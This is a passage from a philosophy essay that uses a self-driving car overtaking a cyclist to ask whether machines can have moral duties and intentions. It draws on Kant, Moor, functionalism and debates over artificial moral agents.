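# Imitating Moral Duties and Intentions in Self-Driving Cars

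## Duties, intentions and a car overtaking a cyclist

In a self-driving car, software does all the driving, at least in some conditions. The software has to do things that people treat as moral requirements for human drivers, such as keeping away from cyclists, giving way to pedestrians and slowing down near a school. A person may do these things out of duty. Engineers can build a car that does them without settling whether a machine could have a duty or an intention. Philosophers disagree about what such a car lacks and whether the lack matters on the road, and the example of a car overtaking a cyclist illustrates most of the disagreement.

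Take a two-way street with lanes 3.0 m wide. A cyclist rides near the kerb, with the outer edge of bicycle and rider 0.85 m from it. The car behind is 1.9 m wide, and the required gap is 1.5 m. Adding up from the kerb:

0.85 + 1.5 + 1.9 = 4.25 m

That is 1.25 m wider than the lane, so the car must cross the centre line by that much or wait behind the cyclist. If it overtook without leaving the lane, it would pass 0.25 m from the cyclist.

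Real traffic rules are similar. According to the City of Bonn's guide *The Highway Code*, drivers in Germany must leave cyclists at least 1.5 m, and a driver whose lane is too narrow must wait until it widens or the opposite lane is clear. In Britain, according to Cycling UK's *Changes to the Highway Code*, drivers should leave 1.5 m at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds, in bad weather or at night. Austria requires 1.5 m in built-up areas and 2 m outside them, with some leeway for a car driving at 30 km/h or less, according to the Federal Ministry of Innovation, Mobility and Infrastructure's page *Safety distance*. On an Austrian country road, the car in this scene would have to cross the line by 1.75 m.

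Human drivers do not always keep to such figures. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) reports readings from a distance sensor on a bicycle in city traffic. Of 315 overtaking vehicles, 96 came within the sensor's range. Those 96 passed at a mean distance of 1.69 m, with 32 closer than 5 feet (1.52 m) and one at 0.88 m. The others presumably passed farther away, so the share of close passes among all 315 was probably nearer a tenth than a third.

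A woman driving behind a cyclist is late, and a van is coming the other way. She thinks she could probably squeeze through, but she stays back because squeezing through would endanger the cyclist, and she has no right to do that to him. Once the van has gone, she pulls out over the line and passes. A self-driving car in the same position has software that contains the number 1.5 as the smallest permitted gap to a bicycle. While the van is there, every path past the cyclist would either break that limit or hit the van, so the car follows at the cyclist's speed. Once the van has gone, a path over the line opens up and the car takes it, and a bystander on the pavement could not tell its driving from hers.

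### Acting from duty

A duty is a moral requirement that binds an agent whatever the agent wants. The driver's lateness does not release her from it. *A duty to use autonomous vehicles*, which discusses whether people could have a duty to give up driving themselves, separates duties from other good acts on the grounds that failing to perform a duty is wrong. A driver who squeezes past the cyclist fails in a duty. Waving him ahead at a junction is kind, but a driver who doesn't has usually done nothing wrong.

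Section 1 of the German traffic code, as the City of Bonn summarises it, requires every road user to behave so that nobody is harmed or endangered. The 1.5 m figure makes that general duty measurable for one manoeuvre, overtaking a cyclist.

An intention is the aim for which an agent acts, including the means the agent has chosen to reach it. The driver intends to pass the cyclist safely, and crossing the line is her means of doing so. She also foresees that the motorist behind her will have to brake, but slowing him down is not part of her plan. Another driver could steer the same path with a different intention, such as showing a nervous passenger how well he handles the car. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Most adults are moral agents, but a horse that steps around a fallen rider is not.

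Immanuel Kant gave the classic account of how motive affects an action's moral worth in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). His example is a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price, even a child who would not notice being cheated. If he does it because a reputation for honesty is good for business, he acts merely in accordance with duty. He acts from duty only if he does it because honesty requires it, and Kant held that only actions done from duty have moral worth. A driver who leaves a cyclist 1.5 m of space because she has spotted a police car in the mirror also acts merely in accordance with duty.

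The self-driving car also differs from the shopkeeper, who has a motive, though the wrong kind. On a Kantian view the car has no motive, although philosophers dispute whether a machine could ever acquire one. Its path accords with duty only in the sense that a dutiful driver might have taken the same path.

The number may still be useful. The driver's duty rules out squeezing through, even when she is in a hurry, and the number does the same in the software. It is a functional equivalent of the duty, meaning a mechanism that plays the same part in producing behaviour as a duty or intention does in a person, with or without understanding or will. Similarly, a stored destination and a chosen path can serve some of the functions of an intention.

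The equivalence breaks down fairly quickly, however. Suppose the cyclist has a child on the back and is wobbling in a crosswind. The driver leaves two metres or more without needing a rule about child seats, because she is attending to the danger that such rules exist to prevent. The software leaves 1.5 m unless somebody has programmed it to account for the wind and the wobble, or has trained it on enough similar cases. A functional equivalent like this is a limited simulacrum, because it covers only some situations and some features of morality.

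Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that designers should aim for a limited imitation of moral agency, and that a car needs no moral reasoning of its own. They think designers should restrict the car's behaviour so that it does as little harm as possible, and may borrow some structure from moral theories to do so. The car would then behave as if it were a moral agent in situations where society expects moral agency.

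### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

A machine might take on morality to a greater or lesser degree. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguished four levels that the literature still uses.

An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anybody intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A navigation app that sends lorries down a street full of cycling schoolchildren would also count, even if its developers never thought about cyclists. The designers of an implicit ethical agent have built ethical considerations into it, typically as a safety feature. Moor mentions cockpit alarms that go off when an aircraft gets too near the ground. Automatic emergency braking is a road equivalent, and so is the car with 1.5 in its software.

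Explicit ethical agents go further by identifying and processing ethical information about many kinds of situation and working out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A self-driving car of this kind would represent the cyclist's need for room, the passenger's wish to arrive on time and the purpose of the centre line. It would use these to decide to cross the line on a clear, straight road and to wait before a blind bend, without a separate rule for each. Moor describes such machines as acting from ethics and not merely according to ethics. This sounds like Kant, but Moor requires less because he does not demand consciousness or free will at this level. Full ethical agents have both, and his standard example is a normal adult human, such as the driver in the scene.

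A machine can belong to more than one of these kinds, and the line between implicit and explicit agents is blurry. Software that gives a cyclist more room as the car's speed rises adjusts a rule to circumstances, which is part of what Moor requires of an explicit agent, but it does not resolve conflicts between principles.

Moor thought full ethical agents were too ambitious a goal, at least for the time being, and implicit ones not ambitious enough. Evans and colleagues would settle for something close to the implicit kind, with added rules for cases where people's claims conflict. Which view is right depends largely on how often traffic creates situations that the designers did not foresee. Moor called the lack of common sense probably the most serious objection to ethical robots, but answered that they might still do well enough in a limited set of situations. It is unclear whether driving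 is limited enough for this answer to apply.

### From sensors to steering

Conventional modular software handles overtaking in stages, which *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) lists as perception, localisation, planning and control. Perception software turns readings from cameras and other sensors into labelled objects, such as a cyclist ahead at 18 km/h and an approaching van. Localisation works out where the car is in its lane. Prediction, which some designs treat as a separate stage, estimates where the others could be over the next few seconds; the cyclist will probably ride straight on but might swing out around a drain. The planner, which chooses a path and speed, then compares options such as following, crossing the line now or crossing it later. It discards or penalises paths that break set limits and picks the one with the best score. Control software converts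 that path into steering, throttle and braking, and the cycle repeats many times before the car is past the bicycle. Other cars use a single neural network that maps sensor readings directly to driving actions. An engineer may find no line of code in it that contains the figure 1.5, because the network learned its passing distance from training examples. Developers can also attach text to such examples. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on training driving models, pairs a market scene with a decision to move slightly right within the lane, and with the written reason that the offset separates the car from the cyclist and pedestrians on the left.

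### The trolley problem and the ordinary case

Public discussion of ethics in self-driving cars usually begins with the trolley problem rather than with overtaking. The problem goes back to a 1967 article in which the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track where it will kill five people onto one where it will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later added a bystander who could stop the tram by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept the steering and reject the push, although each sacrifices one life to save five, and philosophers use the two cases to find out which principle explains the difference. Self-driving cars seemed to turn the puzzle into an engineering task. A car whose brakes fail might face a dilemma case, in which every option risks harming someone. People judge a human driver's split-second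 reaction leniently, but a manufacturer decides in advance how every car it sells will respond.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that applying the trolley problem to self-driving cars misuses a philosophical thought experiment and misunderstands the purpose of moral dilemmas. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that the fixation on trolleys keeps experts from noticing design choices that matter far more morally. The tram driver knows exactly what is on each track, whereas a car's software acts on estimates and revises them as it goes.

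The need to decide beforehand, for a whole fleet, does apply to ordinary driving. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists about a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line, which drivers may not cross. The opposite lane was empty and the passenger had a meeting to get to. The case came from a real drive with Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta. Only one specialist, whose field was law, said outright that the car should stay behind. Several said it should overtake, even across the line, both to save time and because a car that stays behind a bicycle frustrates the traffic behind it and can make the cyclist nervous. The interviewers had asked for predictions, and many specialists didn't say what the car should do, so the answers can't be counted as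 votes. Still, they make waiting look less obviously like the dutiful choice.

Waiting behind the cyclist also delays the car. In a simulation in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), a car that followed the cyclist throughout took 35 seconds to reach its goal, while a version that overtook took 18 seconds but broke the keep-right rule.

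### Four tests of adequacy

Whether a limited simulacrum is good enough depends on what one asks of it, and there are four things worth asking.

Developers mostly test whether a car's outcomes are good, using collision rates, compliance with rules and closeness to a reference path. What goes on inside the car doesn't affect the result. By this test, a car that never passes a cyclist at less than 1.5 m would already do better than many of the drivers the bicycle sensor recorded, even though some of them no doubt took their duties seriously.

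A car that squeezes past a cyclist at 0.25 m without touching him causes no injury and saves some time, but he has a legitimate complaint because the car exposed him to a danger it could have avoided. If he instead swerves without warning into a car that had left him ample room, he may be badly hurt without anyone having wronged him. Evans and colleagues observe that in normal driving a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. In the overtaking scene it can do so by waiting, so squeezing past is hard to excuse.

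One test is whether the car's behaviour can be justified to the person harmed. If the car pulls out and the cyclist takes fright and falls, he might accept that it slowed down and left him the full gap, but not that overtaking there saved the passenger 17 seconds. Moor proposed judging a robot's ethical competence partly by the justifications it could give. That looks riskier now that driving models can produce fluent explanations, because, as Suryana and colleagues warn in *CARE-Drive*, these may be rationalisations composed after the fact. The test is therefore meaningful only if the reason given actually shaped the car's path or the designers' choice of limits.

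*Does someone answer for it?* A human driver can apologise, pay a fine or lose her licence. Moor says that when a machine falls short of full agency, people can call it causally responsible and then repair or reprogram it. That may protect the next cyclist, but it gives this one nobody to hold to account. People have to answer for the car instead, whether the manufacturer, the operator or perhaps the authority that let it onto the road. If none of them can fairly take the blame, there is a responsibility gap, a worry also raised in the debate over autonomous weapons. A fleet that passed a million cyclists at a proper distance would still fail this test if nobody had to answer for the one pass that went wrong.

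## Whether a machine can have duties and intentions

The woman waiting behind the cyclist can be held responsible for her driving because she acts for a reason. She waits because squeezing through would endanger him. A self-driving car that acted for a reason of its own might also have duties and intentions, and people might have grounds to blame it for a dangerous pass. If no machine can act for a reason, the 1.5 m limit in the software is only an imitation of a duty, however well it works.

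### The argument from consciousness

In a 2017 book chapter, *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, the philosophers Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that robots are not agents. Their reasoning starts from action and ends at consciousness:

1. A duty can bind only something that acts, and merely moving or reacting is not acting.
2. To act is to do something for a reason.
3. Doing something for a reason takes beliefs and desires, such as the belief that the gap is too small and the desire not to hurt anyone.
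4. Beliefs and desires require phenomenal consciousness, which is the felt side of experience, such as the way pain hurts.
5. Machines have no phenomenal consciousness.

If all five premises are true, a self-driving car never acts and so has no duties. Talbot and his co-authors infer that moral limits on what agents may do would then not apply to it. It would also have no intentions, since only an agent can have them.

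Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why something behaves as it does from the reasons for which an agent acts. If someone misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains his absence but wasn't his reason for staying away. Similarly, the stored limit and the oncoming van explain why the car stays behind the cyclist, without requiring the car to treat anything as counting in favour of staying. But this mechanical explanation doesn't prove that the car has no reasons, since a neuroscientist could explain the woman's braking by events in her nerves and she would still have hers.

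Functionalists reject the claim that beliefs and desires require consciousness. They define a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. The belief that the gap is too small is then whatever state normally results from seeing a small gap and, together with a desire not to hurt anyone, makes the driver stay back. This definition doesn't include any feeling, so a car could in principle have the belief without experiencing anything. Some functionalists would also question whether machines must lack consciousness, because they take consciousness itself to be a matter of function, but they can rebut the argument without that stronger claim.

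*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) argues against the same premise without committing to functionalism. Semler finds that none of the popular theories of belief requires a feeling, whether they define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role. Ordinary examples support this. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, though believing it doesn't feel like anything. Somebody who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard may feel no craving for it, and a person can intend to raise an arm without noticing the intention.

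The examples prove less than the survey of theories, because everyone in them is conscious. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves could accept that people have unfelt beliefs and still deny that something without conscious experience has beliefs. Semler objects that they don't explain what the experience would contribute.

Semler does require access consciousness, meaning that information is available to other mental systems such as memory and reasoning. Madva (2019) explains in *Equal Rights for Zombies?* that Neil Levy thinks moral responsibility needs no other kind of consciousness. A self-driving car has a narrow version of access consciousness. Its estimate of the cyclist's position reaches both the prediction software and the planner, but if the perception software has no category for a child seat, no other part of the car can take the child into account.

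Machines' lack of emotion is another supposed obstacle. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions. Carissa Véliz, whom Semler discusses, thinks that an agent has to feel the pull of moral reasons. Raffaele Rodogno goes further and argues that nobody fully grasps the concept of wrongness without moral emotions. He compares someone without them to a blind woman whose device identifies colours by their light frequency. She can use the word "red" but misses some of its connections to mood. Semler answers that she still has the concept of red and can learn those connections from other people. People also decide well without strong moral feelings, and sometimes against the feelings they have. The driver may feel mostly irritation at being late and still stay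 back.

### Symbols without meaning

Evans and colleagues also deny that machines are moral agents, but their argument concerns meaning. They point out that a computer can only run algorithms, which work on the form of symbols regardless of what they stand for. Programmers and users supply the meaning. Labeling a picture "cat" gives an image classifier no knowledge of real cats, and neither does training, because a trained model holds only correlations between features of data. The same is true when a car's perception software labels a shape "cyclist". If an engineer swapped the words "cyclist" and "wheelie bin" throughout the software, the car would drive exactly as before.

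They add that values such as dignity are not computable, because nobody can describe dignity explicitly enough to teach it to a machine. People who deliberate about it draw on history, a lifetime's education and ideas of a good life, which numbers cannot fully represent. Evans and colleagues conclude that machines cannot make ethical decisions, although what machines do can matter ethically to people.

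The claim about meaning resembles John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. Searle imagines himself in a room, using a rule book to answer incoming Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands no Chinese, and Searle held that a computer running a program understands no more than he does. A functionalist can answer that the man in the room has only slips of paper, whereas cyclists cause the car's "cyclist" state, and that state makes the car keep away from them. Functionalists hold that enough connections of this sort give a symbol its meaning. Searle replied that a camera only adds more symbols. The two sides now disagree about functionalism itself, so the argument from meaning can't refute functionalism without assuming that it is false.

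A car that labels cyclists correctly may not have the concept of a cyclist. Semler thinks that having a concept takes more than this, and plausibly includes being able to recombine it with other concepts. Anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A driver who knows what a cyclist is can think of one as lost, drunk or late for school, but most driving software can represent a cyclist's position and speed and perhaps a few likely manoeuvres.

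A different weakness of the argument about dignity is that people can't define dignity either. In 2015, Purves and Jenkins, with Bradley Strawser, made the related argument that nobody can write morality out as a set of rules, so nobody can program moral deliberation. Semler answers that this is a problem with how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, compare morality with the board game Go, in which programs became expert although people struggle to write down what expert players know. But a game of Go has a clear winner, while there is no comparable measure of how well a car respected a cyclist it passed, and people who label training examples may disagree about it.

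Evans and colleagues argue that designers still have to consider ethics. They imagine a coffee machine that takes no coins. Customers stand in front of it, and its program selects whom to serve. If it serves young men and never old women, people may well call that discrimination, even though the machine has no concept of age or sex. A self-driving car also acts without waiting for a command, so its designers have to limit the harm it can do.

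### Rules from outside

For Kant, a moral agent is autonomous, meaning it gives the moral law to itself. In 2009, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens turned this into a challenge for machine ethics, which White tries to meet in *Autonomous Reboot*. A machine that follows its programmers' rules gets its law from them, so on Kant's view it isn't autonomous. A Kantian machine would also need the freedom to act wrongly, but engineers want machines that reliably act well. Tonkens adds that building a free and rational machine for human purposes would itself be wrong, because it would treat the machine merely as a means. White still thinks that a Kantian machine is possible, and that people would have to give it rights.

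The fact that a self-driving car's rules come from outside can't be the only reason to doubt that it has duties. An instructor probably taught the human driver to leave cyclists a 1.5 m gap. She has made the rule her own because she can ask what it is for and whether she should follow it in an unusual case. She might cross a double yellow line to spare a nervous cyclist a long queue of cars behind him. Today's self-driving cars have no comparable way to question their limits, which many cyclists would welcome.

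### Functional moral agency

Other philosophers hold that a machine can have moral agency in part. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2009), use the term functional morality for a machine's capacity to assess and respond to moral challenges. They place machines on two scales: autonomy, the degree to which a machine works without direct human control, and ethical sensitivity, the degree to which it responds to morally relevant features of a situation. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has no autonomy and a little ethical sensitivity, all of it due to the designer. An aircraft autopilot has plenty of autonomy but hardly any ethical sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, has plenty of ethical sensitivity but hardly any autonomy. The self-driving car with a fixed limit belongs near the autopilot, since it drives without help but responds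 to only a few morally relevant features, such as its distance from a bicycle.

The two scales leave open where agency begins. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a threshold in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They require three things of an artificial agent:

- *Interactivity:* the agent and its surroundings act on each other.
- *Autonomy:* the agent can change its own state without a prompt from outside.
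- *Adaptability:* the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

An agent that meets these conditions is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. A self-driving car is interactive and, in this sense, autonomous. Its adaptability is less clear, because developers normally leave the software unchanged between updates, so one close pass doesn't alter how the car handles the next. Formosa and Ryan define adaptability more loosely, as acting on ethical judgments in complex and novel situations, and a car might do a little of that without changing its rules.

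Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source of the harm, and people can respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Responsibility also requires mental states such as intentions, and only a responsible agent deserves blame. This distinction lets them call a machine a moral agent without claiming that it has a mind. But the resulting agency is thin, because calling the car accountable for a close pass adds little to Moor's observation that the car caused it. Semler describes such accounts as highly revisionary.

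The German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn starts from a standard theory, dating back to David Hume, that a reason for acting combines a belief with a pro-attitude (an attitude in favour of something, such as a desire). On her account, a functional moral agent needs internal states that play these two roles, and the pro-attitude must be moral. These states involve no consciousness and get their meaning from programmers and users, so they are quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. In the car, the estimate that a pass would leave 0.25 m could serve as the quasi-belief, and a heavy penalty on endangering people as the quasi-desire. Misselhorn doesn't hold such a machine responsible, because she thinks responsibility requires free will and real intentionality. She also stresses that it would reproduce only some functions of human moral agency, within a narrow domain.

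Her conditions are stricter than Daniel Dennett's. Dennett lets people ascribe beliefs and desires to a system whenever this helps them predict its behavior. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, can usefully assume that it wants to win, whatever is happening inside it.

Christian List starts from companies, which seem to act for reasons without having experiences. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Philip Pettit argued that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members. Suppose a bus company will tell its drivers to give cyclists 2 m of space if the present gap is dangerous and the timetable has enough slack. Of its three directors, Anna thinks both conditions hold, Ben thinks the gap is dangerous but the timetable is too tight, and Carla thinks the timetable has enough slack but the gap is already safe. If the board votes on each condition separately, both pass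 by two to one and the company adopts the rule. If it votes on the rule itself, Ben and Carla reject it. Voting on the conditions therefore gives the company a reason for its policy, even though two of its three directors oppose the policy.

List and Pettit think that a group can be morally responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgments about the options and controls which of them it takes. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argued that an AI system could in principle be an agent in the way that a company is. But companies consist of conscious people. As Semler notes, someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness can say that a company's moral agency depends on its members. A car's planner has no members who could be ashamed of a close pass, although the engineers who built it could be.

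Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, accepts that a machine could one day bear some responsibility but denies that any does now. In one of Porter's cases, a self-driving car detects a child late because trees cast striped shadows across the road. It asks the passenger to take over, but too late, and hits the child. The car has enough agency to cause serious harm without human intervention but too little to be responsible for it. Porter thinks this could change if adaptive machines came to behave with genuine regard for others, but would assign even those machines only minimal responsibility.

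### What an equivalent needs besides correct movement

A car that leaves a cyclist 1.5 m of room reproduces one result of the driver's duty. Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing morally relevant features, treating them as counting for or against an action, and changing the decision when the reasons change. A moral agent also needs enough understanding to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, give one of its own, and apply the point to a similar case. A driver who understands why she leaves a cyclist room would do the same for a child on a scooter without being taught to separately. Today's cars have some of these abilities.

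| Ability | In the driver | In a self-driving car today |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing what matters | She sees the child on the back and the wobble | It detects road users by type, position and speed, and other features only if developers or training data covered them |
| Treating it as a reason | She counts the danger to the cyclist against squeezing through | A limit or penalty has a similar effect on the path, with no grasp of what the limit is for |
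| Changing the decision | She leaves more room in a crosswind | It responds to changes that its software represents, such as a van leaving the opposite lane |
| Understanding | She can explain the gap and apply the same thinking to a scooter | Some driving models produce explanations, which may not have shaped the path |
| Correction after error | She feels guilty about a close pass and drives differently | Engineers study recordings and update the software |

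The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay about future military robots, proposes a robot equivalent of guilt called "machine guilt." Human guilt works at least partly as error correction, since other people's criticism leads the guilty person to see the situation differently next time. Machine guilt would serve the same function in a robot. The robot would need to represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations would have to change how it rated its options. It would not need to feel pain or be conscious.

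After passing a cyclist at 0.9 m, a car with machine guilt would record that it had wronged him. It would rate the wrong as worse than a needless delay but less bad than a collision, and would penalise close passes more heavily from then on. The current process does some of this less directly. The sensors record the pass, an engineer may notice the recording, and an update may change how every car in the fleet behaves. Most of the correction therefore happens in the company. This process has one advantage over a driver's guilt, which changes only her own driving.

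Moving the correction into the car would create a new danger, because a car that took every hoot as moral criticism would learn to squeeze past cyclists. Motorists stuck behind a waiting car may hoot at it, while the cyclist it is protecting makes no sound. The Gradient has military robots respond to criticism from relevant personnel, but it is hard to say who those would be on a public road.

### If functionalism is true, and if it is false

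A duty is a requirement, not a state of mind, so no theory of the mind can turn a number in a program into a duty. But intending something and recognising a duty are states of mind. If functionalism is true, a machine with a complete functional equivalent of these states would really have them. It would be a moral agent, and duties would bind it as they bind a human driver. Only a limited equivalent would be an imitation. If functionalism is false because mental states need consciousness or something else, even a complete functional equivalent would be an imitation.

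How much a complete equivalent must include depends on the kind of functionalism. Machine functionalism describes a mind as a table of conditionals such as "in state S, given input I, produce output O and go to state S′". One line for the car might read "while following a bicycle, given a clear opposite lane, steer out and go to the passing state". Engineers could write a full table for one overtaking routine, but a full table for the driver's mind would be immensely long. Analytic functionalism takes the connections that define a mental state from everyday ideas about the mind. According to those ideas, someone who intends to pass a cyclist safely also expects to pass him and looks for another way if the first is blocked. Psycho-functionalism takes the connections from scientific psychology, and might require details of human memory and attention that no car shares.

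A functionalist could also say that a machine might have a real but narrow sense of duty. The Gradient argues that a robot could deserve blame for its conduct within its domain while lacking moral abilities outside it. Formosa and Ryan likewise place artificial moral agents on a range from competence in one domain to general competence. Perhaps, then, a car could be a moral agent only about overtaking. But overtaking sometimes requires knowledge from outside that domain. A cyclist who stops and waves his arms may be asking for help, warning of a crash around the bend or quarrelling with a friend, and the driver judges which from what she knows about people in general.

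Whether or not functionalism is true, today's car is a limited simulacrum, and its limits matter in the same way. A car that leaves only 1.5 m for the wobbling cyclist with the child on the back lacks part of what it takes to recognise a duty. If functionalism is false, the car also lacks something that better functions alone could never supply. In both cases the cyclist needs more room, and better software could give it to him.

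Whether functionalism is true matters more for blame. If it is, a car with complete functional equivalents of beliefs and intentions might deserve blame for a dangerous pass, but blaming the car would be a mistake if it had no real beliefs or intentions. Semler thinks a moral agent without consciousness could deserve praise too, although praise meant to make it happy would be out of place.

### The dispute over building moral machines

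Some philosophers doubt that anyone should build artificial moral agents. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) define these as robots that reason morally, beyond questions of safety, without real-time human input. They examine six reasons for building such robots and reject them all. They argue that a machine can work in a morally charged situation without taking on a moral role. For example, the Corti system listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible heart attack, but leaves the decision to the operator. Similarly, a therapy dog can work in a care home with training but no ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also see no need to call safety features moral, such as the sensor that stops a lift door from closing on people. They prefer the term "safe robots" and want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly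 reason ethically.

Formosa and Ryan agree that safety is enough for lift doors and toasters but think that it is sometimes not enough. A machine may need moral judgment if someone will come to harm unless it acts, if one person's safety conflicts with another's, or if safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine. It can't leave that judgment to a human in emergency braking, because there is no time to ask.

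*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from researchers who disagree with one another. Fabio Fossa argues that automating a task that requires moral agency in people gives the machine a moral role. Susan and Michael Anderson want humans to keep some decisions, such as those where people disagree about the ethics. They are glad that ethical machines are not full moral agents, because the blame then stays with the machines' designers and builders. Alan Winfield values the research but is sceptical about using such machines in the real world.

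Driving is a harder case for van Wynsberghe and Robbins than Corti is, because a car can't refer every decision to an operator, and a passenger who has been reading for twenty minutes may not look up in time. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also suggest restricting where unpredictable machines operate, and point out that nobody minds the surprising moves of the Go program AlphaGo because they affect only the game. Developers can restrict a self-driving car to certain streets and certain weather, but they can't control who else will be on those streets.

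Formosa and Ryan's own example suggests, though, that explicit morality may add very little. They describe a car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number to maximise happiness. They regard it as a very simple explicit moral agent that engineers could probably build today, and leave open whether anyone should. Suppose a second car has the same rule, but its developers adopted it because fewer victims mean less compensation to pay. The two cars would drive identically and pose the same risk to pedestrians, but a moratorium on ethical reasoning might ban one and permit the other.

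Evans and colleagues agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins about moral agency but accept, as Formosa and Ryan do, that a car needs some rule for cases in which it can't keep everyone safe. Their Ethical Valence Theory, which weighs road users' claims to safety, is meant to provide that rule without making the car a moral agent.

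## Whether correct outward behaviour is enough

A driver who leaves a cyclist 1.5 m of room does what the traffic code requires, whatever their motive. If nobody owes the cyclist more than that, a self-driving car needs no duties or intentions of its own, and the dispute over its moral agency matters little to the engineers who build it.

### Duties that require no motive

Kant gives the best argument for the view that correct outward behaviour is enough, even though he denied moral worth to the shopkeeper who is honest for the sake of business. He divided duties into those of right, which belong to justice, and those of virtue, which belong to ethics. By his principle of right, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* applies this principle to self-driving cars and explains it by comparing a promise with a contract.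 Ethics requires people not only to keep a promise but to keep it because breaking it would be wrong. A contract is a promise with public features such as an offer and an acceptance, and someone who performs it only for fear of a lawsuit has still done everything it requires. By the same standard, the shopkeeper has given his customers all he owes them.

Duties of right are also the only duties that people may enforce. The threat of a fine can make a driver keep her distance from a cyclist, but it can't make her do so out of respect for him. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* concludes that engineers should build machines that comply with duties of right, not ethical duties. This would avoid Tonkens's problem of how a machine that follows its programmers' rules could be free. A duty of right requires no particular motive, so outward compliance fully satisfies it. Such a car would also not interfere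 with its passenger's choices for his moral improvement, even if he asked it to drive him to a betting shop.

Much of what people owe each other in traffic concerns only outward behaviour. The rules on passing distance, red lights, speed and priority specify what a driver must do, but not why.

Motive does affect some wrongs on the road. A motorist who swerves towards a cyclist to frighten him does something worse than one who misjudges the gap, even if both pass at 0.9 m, and criminal law commonly distinguishes them. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* itself describes the tram driver's obligation as one not to kill another person intentionally. This only slightly weakens the argument that correct outward behaviour is enough, because intention affects how badly someone breaks the duty but no particular intention is needed to comply with it, and a car without intentions can't pass close in order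 to frighten someone.

The paper's claim about precision is weaker. It predicts that duties of right will be much easier to program because engineers can specify them completely without mentioning motives. But a duty that concerns only outward conduct can still be hard to reduce to a formula. Section 1 of the German traffic code, which prohibits road users from harming or endangering anyone, doesn't mention motives, but it also doesn't specify how much extra room to give a wobbling cyclist with a child on the back in a crosswind. Engineers need to know that distance in advance, whereas a court can decide afterwards whether a driver left enough room.

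Legal duties can also conflict. Suppose one local law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids them to stop in front of military bases, and an official puts up a stop sign in front of a base. If O means "it is obligatory that" and p stands for stopping, the driver faces both Op and O¬p. The standard logic of obligation contains the theorem

¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

and so excludes such a conflict. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* argues that the conflict is real and that consistency is something justice demands of lawmakers. Nobody can rightfully enforce either law at that spot until a public authority has revised one of them. Software for such a car should therefore be able to represent the contradiction and also require its removal. The paper leans towards logics of belief revision, which make every change to the rules explicit.

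The paper treats dilemma cases in the same way. In one example, five people are illegally crossing an American interstate, and a self-driving car can't brake in time. It could swerve, but that would kill a motorcyclist in the next lane. The paper predicts that if the manufacturer has to pay for every death regardless of fault, it will program the car to swerve, because one death costs less than five. In a state where victims at fault get nothing, the paper expects the car to stay on course and kill the five. It accepts both outcomes as legitimate, and adds that where no law covers the case, any choice is legal.

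The paper wrongly treats a financial incentive created by a liability rule as a legislative decision about whom a car may kill. The rule only settles who pays after a death. The motorcyclist's family could fairly ask why he had to die, and the lower cost of his death is a poor justification under a theory founded on equal freedom. A legislature could pass a law that did settle whom a car may kill, but its members would need some grounds for choosing one rule over another, and duties of right alone don't provide any.

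### Decisions made for no reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that a decision about life and death can be wrong because whoever makes it lacks the right reasons, even if a good person would have decided the same way. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes their main example. A sociopath joins the army of a country that is defending itself against an invader. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he doesn't see hurting them as a reason against doing anything. He likes following orders, spares civilians and never uses more force than the laws of war allow. The three think that anyone who is uneasy about sending this man to kill should be equally uneasy about sending an autonomous weapon, because it can't act for moral reasons either.

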